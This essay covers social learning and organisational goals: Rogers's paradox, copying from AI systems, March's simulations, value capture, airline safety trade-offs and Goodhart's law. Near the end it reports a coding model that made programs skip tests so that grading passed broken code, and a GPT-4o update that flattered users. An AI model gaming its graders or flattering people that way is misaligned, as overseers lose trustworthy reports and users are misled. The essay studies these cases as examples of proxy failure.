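The first copiers do very well, because almost everyone they copy has just studied the environment. They leave more offspring, so copying spreads. But as it spreads, more animals copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. Copying stops spreading when 75% of the animals copy, because copiers then do no better than those who learn for themselves. The average fitness is then 1.5, the same as before anyone copied.

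This result is known as *Rogers's paradox*. The population would do better if only half of it copied, but then anyone still learning alone could gain by copying instead. Rogers concluded that if culture does help people, the reason must be something his model leaves out.

### Checking what one has copied

Agents in the model cannot notice when a copied behaviour isn't working. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed adding this ability to resolve the paradox. A *critical social learner* copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong.

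Suppose that every snerdwump copies first and can recognise a wrong behaviour without effort. Disturbances come in one generation in five, and half of them leave the right behaviour unchanged, so a copied behaviour is right 90% of the time. An animal that copies the right behaviour has a fitness of 2, while one that copies a wrong behaviour has to study the environment and ends up with 1.5. The average fitness is 1.95, much better than the 1.5 in Rogers's model.

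Nearly all of this gain depends on the check being easy. If animals could recognise a wrong behaviour only by studying the environment from scratch, every animal would lose ½ in every generation, and copying would have no advantage.

Copiers can also benefit from testing that others have already done. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports a computer tournament between strategies for learning in a changing world. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did remarkably well, even when learning alone took no more effort than copying. The paper's explanation is that individuals often performed the best behaviour they knew, so copiers avoided their failed experiments.

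For example, suppose behaviours are worth anything from 0 to 100 points, with every value equally likely. Someone who tries a new one at random gets 50 on average. Someone who copies a person using the best of four random behaviours gets 80 on average. The snerdwump doesn't have this advantage, since it has only two behaviours and never compares them.

The winning strategy learned almost entirely by copying, and gave less weight to older information. Discounting older information is sensible in a changing world, and easy if the agent remembers when it learned something. But a strategy's success against its rivals doesn't show that a whole population should adopt it, since some agents still have to find the behaviours that others copy.

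### Learning from AI systems

Copying has become much easier now that people can ask an AI system trained on what other people have written. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in a world that had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who knew the right behaviour had a 93% chance of surviving each step, compared with 85% for the rest. Those who tried to learn for themselves succeeded 62.7% of the time after allowing for the effort. The others could, without effort, consult an AI system whose answers were right as often as the average person's.

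The population's understanding settled at a score of 0.58, the same as when everyone had to learn alone. The AI system made copying easier without adding new information, and people copied until copying no longer gave them an advantage.

Collins and colleagues then tested two ways for people to be more careful. In the first, people could consult the AI system only when it was more likely to be right, on average, than they were to succeed alone. This made them rely on it much less, but didn't improve the population's long-run understanding. In the second, people looked at the AI system's answer and, if it was wrong, learned for themselves. This raised understanding, but less so when the world changed very quickly.

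Rogers's argument explains the difference. Copying spreads until it is about as good as learning alone, so people gain little by choosing whichever source is better on average. But looking at a particular answer gives them new information. If the AI system and a person working alone are each right 60% of the time, someone who can recognise the system's wrong answers and then try alone will succeed $1-0.4\times0.4=84\%$ of the time.

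Unlike the simulated people, who could always tell whether an answer had worked, real people often can't. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes accept wrong answers from AI systems because they lack confidence in their own ability. Someone can check a computer program by running it, but it could take Kate ten years to find out whether she got good career advice.

The result also changes if the AI system can study the world for itself. Many systems already learn by playing against themselves or by running the code they write. In the simulation, the population's understanding rose substantially when the AI system could learn this way easily and was usually right. When it learned easily but was often wrong, understanding fell unless people checked its answers.

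Copying may also make people worse at learning alone. In another version of the model, each use of the AI system reduced a person's chance of learning alone by a tenth, so seven uses more than halved it. The population ended up with a poorer understanding than critical learners who kept their skills. When people could also learn from one another, with some extra effort, they gradually turned to other people and their understanding stayed high. The figure of a tenth was illustrative and the skills never recovered in the model, so the result is a reason to measure the effect in real people rather than an estimate of its size.

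Different people could also use different sources. In a version with three AI systems, *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) found that matching each learner to a particular source raised collective understanding above Rogers's level. This matching still requires someone to know which source suits which learner.

### Copying too fast

In Rogers's model, copying causes trouble because the world changes, but James March found that it can also do harm when the world stays the same. His 1991 paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* simulates an organisation whose members have different beliefs about a fixed reality. The organisation has an official code, which represents things like its manuals and training. Members gradually adopt the beliefs in the code, and the code gradually changes to match the beliefs of members whose beliefs are more accurate than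 those in the code.

The organisation generally ended up knowing more if its members were slow to adopt the code, particularly if the code learned quickly from them. Members who adopted it quickly lost their own correct beliefs before the code could learn from them.

A simpler example shows what is lost. Suppose a hospital is writing a manual, and each of nine nurses has an independent 60% chance of being right about some procedure. The first edition follows one nurse's opinion, so it has a 60% chance of being right. Before the second edition, the hospital asks all nine and goes with the majority. If the nurses have kept their own opinions, the new edition has a 73% chance of being right. If they have all adopted the first edition's answer, they will all give the same opinion, and the chance stays at 60%.

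March also found that some staff turnover could help when members learned the code quickly. Newcomers usually knew less than the people they replaced, but what they knew was more likely to be missing from the code.

A new nurse can still follow the manual, which is probably better than her own judgement on most points, while keeping a note of where she disagrees. The hospital then gets consistent treatment without losing her opinion. In March's terms, she is slow to change her beliefs, though she changes her behaviour at once. Her notes only help if the hospital asks for them and can tell when they are right. In March's model, the code could always be updated from the members whose beliefs were more accurate, but real managers may listen to whoever is most senior.

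### When a measure becomes a value

People can take over an organisation's goals as well as its beliefs. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one common way this goes wrong *value capture*. Someone starts with rich values that are hard to put into words. An institution or a device provides a simplified version, usually a number, and the person comes to reason with that version instead. Nguyen's examples include students who come to care about their grades and fitness tracker users who come to care about their step counts.

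Suppose the walker buys a step counter, which at first is a useful reminder. A year later, the walker is pacing round the kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000 steps, and has stopped going to the woods because the path is too rough to walk quickly. The step count is an incomplete proxy for health and pleasure, and in value capture the agent also stops caring about what the proxy leaves out. An employee who chases a sales target for the bonus may still know and care that the customers are unhappy, whereas the walker no longer minds about the woods and judges the year a success.

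Nguyen argues that people who let this happen hand over the work of fitting their values to their own lives. An institution needs a measure that means the same thing for everyone, so the measure leaves out details that matter only to particular people. A university can use grades to compare thousands of students, but grades don't show whether a student has found a subject she loves.

Simple measures can still be useful. Nguyen has written admiringly about games, in which people try hard to score points and then stop caring about them when the game ends. Someone could treat a step target the same way, pursuing it for a month and then dropping it. Value capture happens when a person has no such point at which to set the score aside.

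A lasting change of values isn't always a loss. Callard's music student deliberately adopts a standard she doesn't yet understand, and she may be right to do so. So a limited agent can't protect itself simply by refusing every goal that conflicts with its present ones.

### Telling good borrowing from bad

An agent that had to verify everything it borrowed from other systems would lose most of the benefit. Suppose a rule from the hospital manual is wrong one time in ten, each mistake loses Kate 10 points, and a check that always catches the mistake takes 2 points' worth of effort. If she trusts the rule, she loses 1 point on average, which is less than the effort of checking, so she shouldn't check it. If she moves to a children's ward, where she expects the rule to be wrong three times in ten, her average loss rises to 3 points and she should start checking.

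She therefore needs a rough idea of how well the rule fits her situation. She can ask whether the people who developed it faced the same problem and would have found out if they were wrong. A rule for cleaning wounds may meet both conditions. A senior surgeon's advice on how to choose a career may meet neither, since the surgeon chose only once, decades ago, and never saw how the alternatives would have turned out. Agreement among many colleagues is weak evidence if they all learned the advice from the same surgeon.

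Borrowed values are harder to check than borrowed rules, because the agent may end up using the new value to judge itself. The learner that went round in loops had this problem, and so does the walker with the step counter. One precaution is to write down beforehand what the new goal is supposed to bring, such as better sleep or more time outdoors, and to review the list after a few months. If the step count has doubled and nothing on the list has improved, the walker has good reason to doubt the target, even if reaching it is satisfying.

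The list itself may need changing, as it would if the music student had written down only that she wanted entertaining evenings. Then it matters whether the source of the new standard can respond to her. A teacher can explain what she is failing to hear, and try a different piece if she still doesn't hear it. The step counter, by contrast, keeps its target at 10,000 steps even when the walker has injured a knee.

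## Observed conflicts and failures of goals in organisations and AI systems

Unlike the walker, who can take off the step counter, an employee usually can't ignore a sales target. Firms set goals for hundreds or thousands of people, whose own goals often differ from the firm's. Economists once avoided this problem by treating a firm as a single agent that maximises profit and has all the knowledge it needs. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and James March (who later wrote the essay on foolishness) instead described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who bargain over its goals.

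### Living with goals that conflict

Cyert and March thought that a typical firm has goals for production, stock, sales, market share and profit. These goals often clash. At a furniture maker, for example, the sales department wants a full warehouse to deliver tables quickly, while the finance department wants a nearly empty one because unsold tables tie up money. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, notes that a firm's goals may have no common scale. The furniture maker's managers might not know how many late deliveries they should accept to save £1,000 in interest.

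According to Cyert and March, firms mostly carry on without resolving the conflict. They give each department its own part of the problem, so the sales staff worry about deliveries, not interest payments. Each department also accepts any result that is good enough. Suppose the sales staff are content with at least 300 tables in stock and the finance staff with at most 500. A stock of 400 satisfies both, although neither would have chosen it. Managers also deal with one complaint at a time. If customers complain about late deliveries, the firm builds up its stock, and if the bank complains about the firm's debts months later, it sells some off.

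The creature in Simon's maze managed hunger and thirst in much the same way, which worked because it had time to spare. A firm needs spare resources to do this. Cyert and March called these *organisational slack*, the difference between the firm's resources and the minimum it must pay to keep everyone in the coalition. Slack therefore includes any wages and dividends above that minimum. If a recession uses up the slack and the finance department will accept only 250 tables, no stock level will satisfy both departments, and they will have to confront the disagreement they had been avoiding.

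Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations suggested that organisations can benefit from dividing goals among departments and from pursuing them one at a time. The simulations didn't show which goals real managers put first.

### Safety and profit at airlines

In a 2019 paper, Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve tested whether airlines look after their profits first and spend money on safety once they can afford to. They studied what airlines did with their planes after an accident, and summarise the work in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. An airline can make its fleet safer by replacing a model with a poor record, but this often means selling the old planes at a discount and buying replacements at a premium.

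Gaba and Greve combined fleet and accident records for airlines worldwide. They counted only accidents that left a plane permanently unfit to fly, and compared how more and less profitable airlines responded to them.

Among airlines with above-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and the more profitable ones by 29%. Relative to what each group would otherwise have sold, the less profitable airlines sold about 20% more than the more profitable ones. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell than the more profitable ones, so low profits seem to have mattered more when an airline's safety record was also poor.

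Gaba and Greve conclude that managers give priority to whichever goal seems more important for the firm's survival. A struggling airline might not survive a scandal that a rich one could, so if they are right, falling short on profit can make managers pay more attention to safety. A fixed order of priorities would not predict this.

Another possible explanation is that an accident drives passengers away, and an airline with low profits may then have to sell planes it can't fill. The less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when the media coverage of their fleet was worst, but this fits either explanation. Their purchases are better evidence for Gaba and Greve's view, since these airlines tended to replace the planes with models with better reputations.

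Passengers are not necessarily safer with a struggling airline. Gaba and Greve say that profitable airlines generally have better safety records, and that an airline's record tends to decline when its margins are low. They suggest that senior managers may replace planes partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere.

In a study reported by BYU, Peter Madsen found that an airline's accident risk was highest when it was very close to its financial targets and fell as it got further from them in either direction. A plausible reason is that an airline just short of its target can reach it by postponing some maintenance, while one far short can't and one far ahead doesn't need to.

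### Manufacturers with several objectives

Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, used data on French manufacturers' objectives and results to test whether a firm does better on a measure when it makes that measure an objective, and worse as it adds other objectives. The data supported this for most objectives, but not all. In this respect the real firms resembled Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated ones.

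*What Do Multiple Objectives Really Mean for Performance?* also suggests that having several objectives makes the trade-offs between them less severe, so a firm doesn't necessarily do best with only one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one factory pursues only low costs, and cuts them by 10% while its defects rise by 8%. Another pursues both low costs and fewer defects, and cuts its costs by 5% and its defects by 2%. The second factory saves less, but its owner might well prefer the result.

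The loss from adding objectives also depends on how the firm organises its work. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* advises firms to keep a commercial and a social goal together when one activity serves both, and to separate them when they need different activities and skills. A bakery that trains unemployed people serves both goals whenever it bakes bread, but one that spends its profits on a school could leave the school to teachers.

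Researchers are still working out when it is better for all managers to pursue all of an organisation's objectives. The Strategic Management Society's *Moving from Purpose to Objectives to Performance* describes a computer model used to examine the advantages of this arrangement.

### How pressure spoils a measure

Once a firm has settled on an objective, it still has to measure it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) offers a general explanation of why measures go wrong when people pursue them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. In this account, a *regulator*, such as a government or an employer, has a goal it can't easily observe, so it rewards or selects others according to a proxy. The proxy comes under pressure to drift away from the goal when it has consequences for those the regulator is judging and there are ways to raise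 it that don't serve the goal.

In Hanoi in 1902, French officials feared an outbreak of plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. The corpses piled up and became a nuisance, so officials began paying for tails instead, and offered the public one cent for each. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents began breeding rats for their tails. When officials ended the scheme, residents released the now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

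The table uses invented numbers to show how the reward changed what was worth doing.

| What a resident does | Tails per hour | Effect on the rat population |
|---|---|---|
| Kills rats in the sewers | 4 | Falls |
| Cuts off tails and lets the rats go | 6 | Stays the same |
| Breeds rats at home | 12 | Rises |

As long as everyone hunts in the sewers, the number of tails handed in is a good measure of dead rats. But the bounty also gives people a reason to look for quicker ways to get tails, such as farming rats. A larger bounty makes this worse, because a rat farm isn't worth setting up for a few cents.

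Other pressures sometimes keep a proxy useful. A manager may notice cheating, and a firm that rewards the wrong things for too long may go bankrupt. Economists' models imply that an employer should attach weaker rewards to a measure that is easier to distort, which may be why many firms pay fixed wages. But these safeguards can fail or come too late. At the bank Wells Fargo, strong incentives to sell extra products led staff to open accounts without customers' knowledge.

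In a commentary published with the paper, the social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols objects that the real problem in Hanoi was the French goal of building an ideal France in the tropics. The sewers the French built were a perfect home for rats, so no way of counting dead ones could have solved the problem. He adds that abstract goals such as justice never have an exact measure, and that institutions can survive for centuries on proxies that only make people feel they are succeeding. John and colleagues agree that some goals should be abandoned, but reply that an imperfect measure can still help people get closer to a worthwhile goal.

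Some details of the Hanoi story support Fernández-Dols's view. While officials were paying for whole rats, the number of corpses rose very quickly, yet the rat population didn't seem to fall. If most of those corpses came from the sewers, the catchers couldn't kill rats as fast as they bred, and the scheme was failing before paying for tails made cheating easy.

In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues distinguish *open* proxy failure, where a measure is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, from *closed* proxy failure, where it gets worse because people pursue it. The two can call for opposite remedies. In the early months of the rat bounty, paying more people to catch rats might have helped, but once residents were breeding them, a higher bounty would have produced more rats.

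The psychologist Bruce Burns blames a conflict of interests, since the officials wanted fewer rats and the residents wanted a steady income. He contrasts this with a rule for treating heart attacks that uses at most three yes-or-no questions. Doctors have little reason to cheat on it, because they and the hospital both want to help the patients. If he is right, the way to fix a bad proxy may be to bring people's goals closer together instead of looking for a better proxy.

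Proxies can also fail in processes that involve no intentions, such as natural selection. Newborn opossums have to crawl to their mother's teats, and one observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that the race selects for healthy young, but a weaker newborn that has put most of its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one.

Training an AI system can meet both of John and colleagues' conditions. Engineers score the system's outputs and adjust it to raise the score, so any easier way to score well tends to become more common. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a model it was training to write code had learned to make programs quit early or skip the tests, so that the grading software passed code that didn't work. The following month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, partly by rewarding answers like those users had marked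 with a thumbs-up. Users who tried the new version tended to like it, but it flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company concluded that the extra reward had weakened the effect of its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

One remedy is to use several measures. Heather Browning and Walter Veit point out in another commentary that animal welfare researchers long relied on signs of stress, such as hormone levels, which don't show whether an animal has any positive experiences. They recommend choosing a few measures that capture different parts of welfare, since it is harder to improve all of them without improving the animals' lives. For a firm, though, Obloj and Sengul's results suggest that each extra objective tends to lower performance on the others.

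### Whether managers set too many targets

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, argue that managers rely too much on specific, difficult targets. They accept that hundreds of studies have found that such targets raise performance. But they compare targets to a prescription drug and argue that researchers have mostly ignored the side effects of using them.

In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears told its car repair staff to bring in $147 an hour. Staff across the company overcharged customers and carried out unnecessary repairs. The chairman later admitted that the way Sears set goals had created an environment where "mistakes did occur".

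In one experiment that Ordóñez and colleagues also cite, students corrected a paragraph that contained both grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Those told to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds than those told to correct the grammar or told to correct the content. In another, people with difficult goals for both the quantity and the quality of their work sacrificed quality. In a third, people with a specific, difficult goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially if they had only just missed it. The airlines that Madsen studied were also at most risk when they were close to their targets, perhaps because a small lapse is most tempting when it is enough to reach the goal.

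Locke and Latham, who had long advocated difficult goals, responded angrily in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). CBS News described their main charges as too much reliance on anecdotes and generally poor scholarship. Locke and Latham also asked whether the finding about cheating was typical, and pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

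Ordóñez and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that the finding was unusual because so few experimenters give people a chance to cheat. In most laboratory studies of goals, people also can't take ruinous risks or neglect something important that nobody measures. This is a good reply, because even many studies that found no harm are weak evidence if most couldn't have found any. But it doesn't show that harm is common at work. Ordóñez and colleagues accept that anecdotes don't prove causes, and that they can't yet say when managers should set targets.

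They compare the managers' position to that of the drug company Merck, which began to hear of heart attacks among people taking its arthritis drug Vioxx soon after regulators approved it in 1999, but didn't withdraw it until 2004. A manager who hears a few worrying stories about targets also has to decide what to do before anyone has proof. The decision depends on how much of the targets' benefit the precaution would lose. Sears could have kept its target and inspected a sample of its repairs, and a few stories are enough to justify that, but they are a weaker reason to abandon a method that many experiments have found to work.

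### Why case histories can mislead

In 2002, General Motors had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a target of 29%. Executives wore pins with the number 29. To sell more vehicles, the company offered interest-free loans and lost money on each sale, and by 2009 it was close to bankruptcy. Ordóñez and colleagues see this as another example of a harmful target. But GM also had enormous pension commitments and faced a financial crisis, so we can't know how much the target contributed to its decline.

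Collecting more cases like this wouldn't settle the question. Suppose that 900 firms out of 1,000 set sales targets, and that 2% of firms have a scandal whether they set targets or not. Then 18 of the 20 scandals will happen at firms with targets, even though the targets make no difference. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often scandals happen at firms without targets and how many firms with targets never have one, but journalists seldom write about repair shops that meet their quotas honestly. Similarly, John and colleagues' examples are good evidence that proxies can fail in many kinds of system, but they don't show how often this happens.

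A survey of many firms can include the successes, but firms' reasons for choosing their objectives can bias the results. Suppose that factories where 8% of products are defective adopt a quality objective and reduce this to 6%, while factories with 4% adopt no such objective. A comparison would then show more defects in the factories with the objective, even though the objective had cut their defects by a quarter. The bias can also go the other way, if managers choose objectives that they already expect to meet. This could account for part of Obloj and Sengul's finding that firms do better on the measures they pursue. Comparing each factory with its own past would help, but a factory that sets a target after an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway.

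The airline study is less open to this problem, because accidents happen partly by chance. If an airline sells more planes after an accident, it is probably responding to the accident. But profitability doesn't depend only on chance. Well-run airlines may earn more and may also have replaced their worst planes earlier, leaving them fewer to sell.

An employer could learn more by introducing a target at some randomly chosen branches before the others. It would have to record things the target leaves out, such as complaints and repeat customers, and continue long enough for any damage to appear.

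AI developers can run such comparisons more easily, since they can train the same model with and without a particular reward. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and the company thought that together they might have caused the flattery. Retraining the model with one change removed at a time would show how much each contributed, though this takes a lot of computing power. Outsiders have less evidence of how often such failures happen, because they mostly hear about the ones that developers notice and decide to publish.
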